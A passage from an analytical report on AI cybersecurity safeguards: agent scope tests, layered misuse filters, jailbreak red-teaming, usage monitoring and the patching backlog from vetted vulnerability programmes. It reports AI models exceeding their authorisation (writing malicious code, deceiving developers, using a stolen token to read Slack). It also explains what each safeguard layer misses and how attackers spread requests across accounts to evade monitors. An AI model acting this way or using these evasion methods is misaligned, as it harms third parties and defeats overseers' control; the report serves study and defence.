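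OpenAI points out that the zero in the decoy test covers only two planted services, during unusually hard exercises. Astra's written reasoning also discussed how OpenAI might be testing it more often in these exercises than in simulated everyday work, mostly whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model that identifies a task as a possible test might behave better than it would on a real job. However, OpenAI did not build decoy exercises to train Astra for this test. It had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the result is some evidence that this training carried over.

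Riley reports that, in the decoy tests of the specialised models, GPT‑6 Cyber went out of scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. When OpenAI added the safety instructions it uses in deployment, GPT‑6 Cyber's rate fell to zero. It would be unwise to treat these figures and Sol's 56% as a single trend, because OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in late September and the earlier runs used only the hardest tasks.

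GPT‑6 Cyber's result is also weaker evidence than Astra's of how a model will behave in new situations. According to Johnson, GPT‑6 Cyber's training included a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident, which the decoy test also draws on. A model that has practised on similar cases could pass the test and still misjudge an unfamiliar one.

### Limits that nobody has spelled out

In a different test, AISI gave Astra a hard cybersecurity exercise that seemed to have internet access by accident, and in which earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was in bounds, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%. In some of these runs, it wrote malicious code for other people's open-source projects and invented identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went out of scope in only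 2 of 500 runs.

Astra reasoned about scope in every one of the runs that AISI selected as likely to go wrong, so it had not simply overlooked the issue. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

Other language models simulated all the systems in this test, so nobody was harmed. Astra sometimes noticed errors in the simulation. The result is less worrying if it attacks only targets that it correctly recognises as fake, which AISI was still investigating. OpenAI reports that Sol took two unauthorised actions outside a simulation, during AISI's own tests, which had the same gap in instructions, with no explicit rules about using the internet.

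Clear limits in a prompt therefore seem to work much better than claims of authority. A user has little to gain by falsely telling a model to do less, so the model can take a typed restriction at face value even though it should doubt a typed permission.

No set of instructions covers everything, though. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled the next step in 54,218 of its employees' past programming tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, an employee had asked for help finding the fault behind duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the company's chat system, although nothing in the conversation gave it permission to use the token.

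Training a model to stay in scope mainly protects other people from an honest user's agent. GPT‑6 Cyber is supposed to stay within the scope a researcher sets, but a dishonest researcher can include somebody else's server in that scope. OpenAI advises customers to run security agents in isolated environments, specify the authorised systems and actions, and enforce those limits with permission settings outside the model. These settings can stop an agent that misreads its instructions, but the customer chooses them, so they are no evidence that the customer has any right to test the target.

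## Tests of misuse filters and usage monitoring

If a customer lies about what a security test may cover and the model accepts the lie, only the developer's filters and monitoring can catch it. OpenAI and Anthropic run several such safeguards at once, so that if an attacker gets past one, the next may stop them.

### What each layer sees

OpenAI's system card for Astra describes layered safeguards, starting with training the model to refuse harmful requests. During a conversation, a fast classifier also checks whether each message concerns cybersecurity or dangerous biology and chemistry. If it does, the message goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a language model that is trained to apply OpenAI's rules and can block the answer.

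For higher-risk uses, another classifier reads Astra's activations. If they suggest that harmful text is coming, the system stops sending the answer to the user while a separate check examines it. The system then resumes sending the answer or ends it.

OpenAI also reviews accounts that reach a risk threshold. Instead of suspending an account, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, block more of its requests or suggest that the user apply for trusted access.

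| Layer | What it sees | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The current conversation | False claims about the user, and requests made elsewhere |
| Classifiers on text | The wording of requests and answers | Disguised meaning, and who is asking |
| Classifiers on activations | The model's internal activity as it writes | Harm that leaves no pattern the classifier has learned |
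| Review across conversations | Patterns over time, sessions and accounts | Deleted records, and accounts it cannot link |
| Account risk levels | The user's history | New accounts, and stolen ones with a clean history |
| Later investigation | Stored evidence, with time for human judgement | The chance to prevent harm that has already happened |

Extra layers help only if they fail on different attacks. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. OpenAI therefore trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers.

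### Trained refusal under attack

In one test of trained refusal, OpenAI used a fixed set of jailbreaks that other AI models had written to work on earlier GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), and GPT‑5.6 Sol refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

OpenAI ran this test without its production classifiers, so the figures measure only the first layer of defence. An attacker using the public product would face more obstacles.

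The comparison probably makes Astra look better than it is, because the prompts were designed to beat its predecessors. Some of the attacking models had also produced training data for Astra. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, to check that Astra had learned more than the patterns in those models' attacks. The published score combines both halves.

A 91.5% refusal rate still lets through about one prompt in twelve, and attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 59% of the time, but real attempts are not independent, since a model that firmly refuses one version of a request may refuse the others too. OpenAI's second test better reflects repeated attacks. Its attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the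 attacker is allowed. Astra also improved on earlier models on this test, even though the attackers were quite different from those used in training.

A model can also score well by refusing too much. GPT‑6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT‑6 family, refused 87.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT‑6 Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse even legitimate requests. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra handled 97.0% of dual-use prompts safely, up from 91.1% for GPT‑5.6 Sol, but its refusals of harmless prompts doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

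### What classifiers add and what they cost

Anthropic has published detailed trials of constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model uses this list to generate examples for training the classifiers. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer while the model was writing it.

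Sharma and colleagues reported the first trials, which mainly concerned chemical and biological weapons, in the 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*. Volunteers spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many different forbidden requests. Nobody found one that drew out detailed answers to all ten test questions, but the prototype they tested refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

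Anthropic then built a more practical version of its classifiers and tested it on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing.

Anthropic also put a protected model online in February 2025 and invited the public to attack it. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels within about a week, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. The artificial prompts were useful for comparing versions, but a low success rate on them did not mean that determined attackers would fail.

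In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They explained that the old system had a weakness because it examined answers in isolation. The new one reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Classifiers that need little computation screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to one that needs more, and the system also uses the model's activations. This cut computation to a fortieth of what running the full classifier on everything would require. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

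The same results are unlikely in cybersecurity, because security professionals ask for exploits as part of their job. Very few people ask for help with chemical weapons, so a filter can block the subject while affecting hardly anyone.

OpenAI's tests show how much ordinary defensive work a cybersecurity filter can block. Daybreak Blue lifts only the classifiers' blocks, so comparing results with and without it gives a fair idea of what the classifiers do.

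| Completed tasks | Sol, ordinary account | Sol, Blue | Astra, ordinary account | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Imitating an attacker in a red-team exercise | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

OpenAI chose these tasks to check whether its safeguards got in the way of useful defensive work, and the safeguards clearly did. To keep proof-of-concept exploits from attackers, the filter blocks them for nearly everyone and relies on the vetting programme to restore access for legitimate users.

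The model's trained refusals and the classifiers also block different kinds of requests. Even with Blue access, Astra completed only 3.5% of OpenAI's advanced requests, because its trained refusals still applied. For proof-of-concept exploits, the classifiers do most of the blocking. A stolen Blue account would therefore be much more useful to a thief than one would expect from the advanced requests alone.

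### What outside testers found

Developers choose the prompts and the pass mark when they test their own safeguards. OpenAI's internal testers could also read Astra's reasoning and the filters' private rules, which real attackers cannot. Part of their automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a powerful AI chip. Known jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits, but the search found new ones that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it has added protections against the new jailbreaks.

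Four private security companies also attacked Astra's safeguards for OpenAI. They could see which layer had blocked each attempt, which helped them look for weak points. OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that met its criteria for severity. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock a meaningful amount of forbidden behaviour, and testers then checked whether the model remained competent at the task. Less severe jailbreaks may have succeeded. The testers were outsiders, but OpenAI set the criteria and published the result.

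SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's safeguards with its own set of questions. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. They allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI's own score for severe biological requests was 99.8%. The two tests used different questions and grading, so the gap does not mean that either is wrong, but it is a good reason not to rely on the developer's figure alone.

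GPT‑5.5's safeguards did worse in AISI's test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked even when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

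Six hours of expert work is still an obstacle. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart and found that the time needed for a universal jailbreak in biology rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Most amateurs would have given up long before that, but a state or a well-funded criminal group would not, and one person could pass a finished jailbreak to many others.

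AISI's US counterpart, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), worked with AISI on Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the two institutes had found universal jailbreaks in versions of the system, and that one of these jailbreaks had led it to restructure the safeguards. CAISI also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This result measures trained refusal, the main protection left once people can download a model.

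Many outside tests of newer models provide no evidence about the filters, because the testers turn them off to see what the model can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) disabled Astra's classifiers for the simulations in which the model attacked out-of-bounds systems, according to *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It did the same when it tested Astra and GPT‑6.2 Astra on a realistic company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect what the models would do in public use.

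Outside testing also depends on the developer's cooperation. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

### Why monitoring needs a memory

A filter that examines one conversation at a time can miss a harmful project spread over many. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. Each request may be harmless on its own, so a stricter filter would mostly block honest people.

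An invented example shows why a longer record helps. Suppose that a certain kind of request is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a defender. One such request tells the monitor very little. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, their ratios multiply, and 20 of them give

1.5^20 ≈ 3,300

Suppose also that there is one attacker for every 891 defenders, as in the earlier vetting example. After those 20 requests, the user is almost four times as likely to be an attacker as a defender. But if the attacker makes four requests from each of five accounts that the monitor cannot link, the odds that any one account belongs to an attacker are only about 1 to 176.

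Assuming that requests are independent overstates the evidence, though. A penetration tester's 20 requests may all look suspicious because the tester writes exploits for a living. A monitor that multiplied the evidence from each request would count the same fact 20 times and assign an innocent person a very high probability of misuse. A longer memory helps most when it adds new kinds of evidence, such as signs that someone has stolen the account.

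In the 2025 paper *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Yueh-Han and colleagues divided harmful goals into harmless-looking steps and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4o. These attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average. The researchers then added a small, inexpensive model that reassessed the whole sequence whenever a new step arrived. With careful instructions, this monitor defended successfully in 93% of cases, and it still worked when they mixed in unrelated tasks.

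That result is encouraging, but the monitor received all the steps as one sequence, whereas a real developer first has to work out which requests belong together. Brown and colleagues studied attacks spread over separate queries in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, also from 2025. They created questions that leading models consistently refused and weaker open-weight models could not answer. Splitting the questions up was an effective way to get help with them, and they recommended defences that track earlier queries. Neither experiment shows how often a monitor would wrongly flag people on a service with millions of users, whose long histories offer many chances for a mistake.

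AISI researchers reached a similar conclusion from the attacker's side in February 2026, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. Their automated attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, using only information about whether each attempt triggered the filter. The finished attack was hard to recognise in a single exchange, but the search for it triggered the filter many times, which monitoring across attempts could detect. The researchers therefore recommended adding such monitoring to filters that check one exchange at a time.

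OpenAI has some evidence on monitoring from tests of AI agents that misbehave on their own. When agents broke into a decoy system, a monitor that saw everything they had done caught both Astra and GPT‑6 Sol every time, even when OpenAI had told the models to hide what they had done. OpenAI thinks the monitor succeeded because the actions were so incriminating. A human attacker who makes each step look innocent would be harder to catch, and the detection rate doesn't measure false alarms.

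Some monitoring gaps come from the way customers connect to a model. One kind of request to OpenAI's API carries no persistent conversation ID, so OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by Astra can check each request but cannot link them into a complete record or automatically pause the conversation.

When a company builds a product on OpenAI's models, thousands of people may share its account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user to requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

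The monitor's findings can affect the earlier layers, because Astra is stricter with accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. This stricter treatment is less severe than a ban, but it can still hurt a defender the system has misjudged. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool".

### Monitoring and privacy

Monitoring usage over time requires records that many customers do not want a developer to keep. Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in December 2024, was an early attempt to reduce this conflict between monitoring and privacy. It uses an AI model to summarise each conversation and remove private details, then sorts the summaries into groups and gives each group a general description. Analysts see the groups rather than the conversations.

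Clio found a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. The pattern across accounts broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did. Clio is less useful against a lone attacker, because it protects privacy by leaving out groups with too few users.

Anthropic later began keeping the conversations themselves for 30 days, a policy it introduced with Fable 5. It says it then deletes the data automatically unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and discarding it immediately is not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse. It also mentions theft of business customers' login details, which is hard to detect without a record of normal behaviour.

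Many regulated companies could not easily accept this retention. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is Anthropic's answer. It went into public beta in November 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. Under the older version of zero data retention, Anthropic's safeguards checked individual requests and kept nothing. EFS adds a check across requests in four steps:

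1. The customer stores its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Automated systems analyse a moving window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of stolen login details, and agents that exceed their instructions.
3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which describes the problem but contains no prompts or answers.
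4. The customer's security staff collect the case and investigate it.

Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations, and Anthropic does not train models or classifiers on them. On Amazon's Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps the data within its systems. Support for Microsoft's service is still to come. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay for the storage. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August that also lets customers keep the data on their own infrastructure.

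EFS suits an honest company with a dishonest employee, a stolen account or an agent that has done more than it was allowed to do. The company wants to know about all of these, and its own staff can tell an authorised test from an attack more easily than Anthropic can. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the queue of alerts, which a large bank can do more easily than a small firm.

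The arrangement is much weaker if the customer is the attacker. A front company would receive the warnings about its own misuse and could ignore them or use them to learn what the monitor detects. Restricting EFS to eligible organisations reduces this risk, but keeping out front companies then depends largely on vetting. EFS also cannot link the parts of an attack spread across several customers if its automated systems analyse each customer's data separately. Anthropic's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the strongest argument for EFS at present is that without it these customers would have had only checks on single requests.

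### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause has already delayed some launches.

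Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The release pause applies to models that could otherwise go to the public, and it depends on the filters rather than a date.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic's current models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, remain available. The company evidently considers its filters good enough for those models but not for their successors. The distinction is reasonable because a more capable model can do more damage each time a filter fails. Missing 5% of attacks might be tolerable when the model can only explain a known flaw, but not when it can find new flaws and exploit them without help.

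The pause also shows how heavily Anthropic's tiered access depends on the filters. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so anyone who gets past Fable's cybersecurity filters has much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users. It is unclear from Amodei's explanation whether the classifiers let through too many attacks or could stop them only by blocking too much legitimate work. Anthropic had cited the difficulty of stopping attacks without blocking too much legitimate work when it kept Mythos from general release in June. Since then it has published a good deal about who may use its strongest models, but outsiders still cannot check how close the filters are to meeting its standard.

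## What vetted defenders have found and fixed

While Anthropic works on those filters, vetted defenders have models that the public can't fully use. Their head start matters only as far as they use it to confirm flaws, patch them and get the patches installed. The published figures for 2026 include well over 100,000 confirmed flaws but only a few thousand patches, and they rarely include how many patches were installed.

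The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes the largest figure, from Anthropic's announcement of 6 October. Members of Project Glasswing verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical. The numbers come from a survey of only some members, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That extrapolation works only if the other members resemble those surveyed, and companies with a lot to report may have been more willing to answer.

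The survey figures track flaws only as far as verification, so they don't show how many of the 129,000 have been fixed. When the project began in April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised a public report within 90 days that would include the fixed flaws the company could disclose. Outsiders can't easily count the fixes themselves because much of the members' code is private.

### The backlog in open-source software

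For its own scans of open-source software, Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that follows findings as far as the patch. These are the counts for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
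| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Work piles up at nearly every stage. The outside firms have reviewed about one candidate in six. They have confirmed thousands more findings than they have reported to maintainers. Some of the unreported findings are duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real bugs that nobody has had time to report. Maintainers have patched about one in eight of the findings they received.

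Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the same counts on 22 May, when maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97. The patched share has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports has tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those months maintainers patched roughly three flaws a day, while the total number of reports grew by 21 a day. At that pace the backlog would take nearly four years to clear, although some of the unreviewed reports will not need a patch.

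Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed these numbers since April and thinks they are damning. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts just 217 fixes in the detailed ledger that accompanies the dashboard. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 in early September. Anthropic's models produced nearly 12,000 new candidates while those 15 fixes were added.

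The figure of 217 is probably too low. Anthropic reveals the ledger's details in stages, and Garrity has traced 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, to Anthropic's work. Comparing fixes with candidates is also unfair, since a candidate is only a possible flaw flagged by a model. But even Anthropic's own, more favourable numbers support the complaint that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed.

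Garrity's reading of the duplicates is less convincing. Their number rose from 2 to about 1,670 in two months, which Garrity takes as a sign that other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports sit in a queue. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "duplicate" as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Flaws that were already known are counted as "withdrawn", and those rose only from 245 to 419. So the jump mostly means that Anthropic had counted some bugs more than once. It had also reported many of them more than once, which wasted maintainers' time.

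### From discovery to an installed patch

One of the first flaws Anthropic described was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical equipment. The flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview found it in the weeks before Project Glasswing launched on 7 April. Anthropic reported it, and a patch existed by launch day, at most a few weeks after the discovery.

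That is probably faster than usual, because Anthropic published technical details only for flaws that already had a patch. The public record also does not show what happened after the patches were released, and Anthropic warns that the patches it counts may not be in wide use.

A more typical finding first has to wait for review. One of six outside firms reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) calls human capacity to validate findings the bottleneck. The firms take the most serious cases first, so severity has to be estimated before review. Claude's estimate matches the firm's in 88% of cases, but it is often too high for the most serious ratings. Of 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms agreed on 170, rated 110 high and rated the other 22 lower.

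The report then goes to a maintainer, who may well be a volunteer. The maintainer has to decide whether the bug matters in their project, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and release it. Maintainers have responded to about seven in ten reports.

The organisations that use the software then test patches themselves. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024, which is a good reason for caution. A hospital that delays a patch for a week to test it may be acting sensibly, although it remains exposed for that week.

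Skipping the outside review gets reports to maintainers sooner but leaves them to sort the real flaws from the false ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 examined by 6 November, 19 described no vulnerability and six described flaws of low severity. VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting a verdict.

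This rate measures something different from the dashboard's 94.2%, which is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed. The firms mostly saw findings that Claude rated as serious, and their confirmed total includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer may decide not to fix. The curl reports came from a service that sends out findings before any person has checked them. One project is also a small sample, and some of the 19 may have been ordinary bugs worth fixing. Still, Stenberg's experience is a better guide than the dashboard's rate to what a maintainer can expect from unreviewed reports.

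### Owners who repair their own code

Flaws are fixed faster when the people who find them also own the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. It didn't have to convince another organisation that each bug was real, and it could release the fixes in a browser update.

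Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. CyberScoop gives no figure for how many Cloudflare has fixed. Cloudflare said the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, more than three times the number that open-source maintainers have patched from all of Anthropic's reports. The comparison is rough, because the flaws that customers patched may have been much less serious on average. But Claude Security ran at the time on Claude Opus 4.8, a model that anyone could use. The speed of repair may depend more on who controls the code than on which model finds the flaws.

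OpenAI's headline numbers also need careful reading, because they combine finding, exploiting and patching. GPT‑6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, which Mozilla rated high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). OpenAI gave Mozilla evidence, repeatable tests and suggested fixes. Mozilla had begun distributing security updates by 7 November, but this doesn't establish that all 81 repairs had reached users.

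OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the automated pipeline behind the 948 exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers. Some AI agents scout for possible flaws and others analyse them. Later stages validate each flaw, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and generate a patch. In one run, the pipeline completed all these steps for 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user take over the whole machine. EconoTimes reports that the model reproduced 1,724 kernel vulnerabilities in total.

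The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices for outside customers, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 patches. Drafting a fix is no longer the expensive part. The price excludes the work of the Linux developers who must check these changes to code that many other systems depend on, and of the administrators who must then install the new kernel. OpenAI says that maintainers are moving quickly to patch the flaws, but a generated patch is only a proposal, so the count of 948 does not show how many flaws have been fixed on running machines.

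### Attempts to speed up repair

On 8 October Anthropic conceded that Project Glasswing's members had found many flaws but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The admission is fairly credible because a company has little reason to undersell its flagship project. It did come in the launch of a new programme, the Anthropic Cyber Mission, which gave Anthropic a reason to stress the remaining risk. But the dashboard supports the admission, and Anthropic had been saying since June that the difficulty now lay in verifying, disclosing and patching flaws.

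The Cyber Mission's free scanning service, OSS Scanner, deals with the shortage of reviewers by going round them. It sends unreviewed, AI-written reports to open-source projects that opt in, as Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, explains. Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, according to Poireault. (The dashboard's lower figure of 3,225 probably reflects the duplicates that Anthropic later stopped counting.)

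This offer is reasonable for a project with paid staff who can sort the reports and would rather have them now than in six months. For a project with one tired volunteer, it might only move the backlog from Anthropic's list to the volunteer's inbox. It helps that the service is optional, so maintainers who can't handle the reports don't have to join.

Defenders also use AI to write patches, a later step in working through the queue of flaws. Claude Security puts each suggested fix in a separate branch of the code for the customer to review, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*. Many Glasswing members also have Mythos write their patches. They use it to check new code before release as well, which keeps some flaws out of the queue.

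Human approval will probably remain necessary for some time. The Hacker News cites work by the software companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-generated patches can introduce new security problems. If reviewers have to read every patch closely, they will lose some of the time saved by generating patches with AI.

Sending engineers on site is the response most likely to help with installation. Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program combines the company's models and threat research with engineers who work alongside the defenders of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a plan to pair them with cybersecurity companies, and Kovacs reports that there are eleven.

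An engineer on site can find out which machines run the faulty software, test the patch and install it at a time that won't interrupt the water supply. Sending engineers is also the slowest response to expand, because each one can be in only one place at a time. Ee and Kraprayoon would add tools for the duller parts of the job, such as keeping an inventory of an organisation's systems and their settings, which a utility needs because it can't patch a server it has forgotten about.

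### What vetted access adds to general access

Vetted defenders have clearly repaired a good many flaws. To know what restricted access contributed, one would also need to know what the same people could have done with a model available to everyone:

gain from restricted access = repairs made with the restricted model − repairs the same teams would have made with the best general model in the same time

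Only the first of those terms can be observed, and only partly. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't measure it separately, because the counts combine Mythos Preview with the company's other models, including public ones.

Publicly available models were finding many flaws before Project Glasswing existed. In February, Anthropic's testers gave Claude Opus 4.6 open-source code to examine, with little or no further guidance. It found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). The 2,100 patches from Claude Security's first weeks also came from a public model. The product's scans have run on Mythos 5 since August, but customers still write the fixes with the ordinary models they have in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Even in this product, restricted access mainly improves the search for flaws, which was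 already ahead of the fixing.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Mozilla. The 271 flaws it found were more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version of Firefox with an earlier Anthropic model. Several other Glasswing members reported that they too were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

These are before-and-after comparisons, so the model was not the only thing that changed. Mozilla's team had more practice by the second search and may have spent more on it. But the first search had presumably removed some of the easier flaws, which would make the later model look worse than it was. Practice alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold increase. GPT‑6 Cyber discovered 81 flaws in the same browser months later, which also suggests that each stronger model finds flaws its predecessors missed, though some of the 81 could be in newer code.

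The gain also depends on how tightly the developer restricts the general model. The Hacker News reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench evaluation. For a user outside the Cyber Verification Program, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. With Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 of the 50.

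Vetting therefore helps defenders partly by lifting filters that the developer itself imposed. This helps penetration testers a lot, but it shouldn't count as a gain over a world in which everybody had the unfiltered model. The result also means that a company with Defense Access can't expect the same help that a red team gets from the model in the same test.

A small organisation can't expect Glasswing's results either. Members such as Apple and Microsoft employ large security teams that would have found and fixed many flaws this year without the model. A regional water company with the same model might find as many flaws but fix hardly any of them. Without a comparison group of similar companies that lacked access, the model's contribution can't be separated from the staff's.

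Most of the counts also come from people with a stake in the result. Members verified their own findings for the October survey, and Anthropic compiled the answers. The open-source ledger has a partial check against this. Anthropic publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each finding before it reveals the details, so anyone can later confirm that the finding existed in that form on that date. The hashes don't help outsiders judge the thousands of entries that remain sealed, and they don't cover the members' private code.

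Of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in the file server Rejetto HFS. Garrity concludes that the flaws are not very useful to attackers, but the patches may instead have arrived in time. Either explanation fits the sample, which leaves out most unpatched flaws because they are generally not yet public.

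Anthropic could better measure whether Mythos leads to more repairs of severe flaws than a public model does. It has far more open-source projects to scan than it can handle at once, so it could randomly choose which ones get a Mythos scan first and which get a scan from a public model on the same budget. Six months later, it could count the severe flaws repaired in each group and ask an outside firm to check a sample of real servers for the patches.

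## Reported cases of misuse and unauthorised access

Developers publish running totals of the flaws that defenders find, but nobody keeps a similar count of the flaws that attackers find. The public knows about misuse mostly from incidents that a developer, a victim or a journalist chose to describe.

### Spies who said they were security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, as SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) notes, but did not publish its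 evidence.

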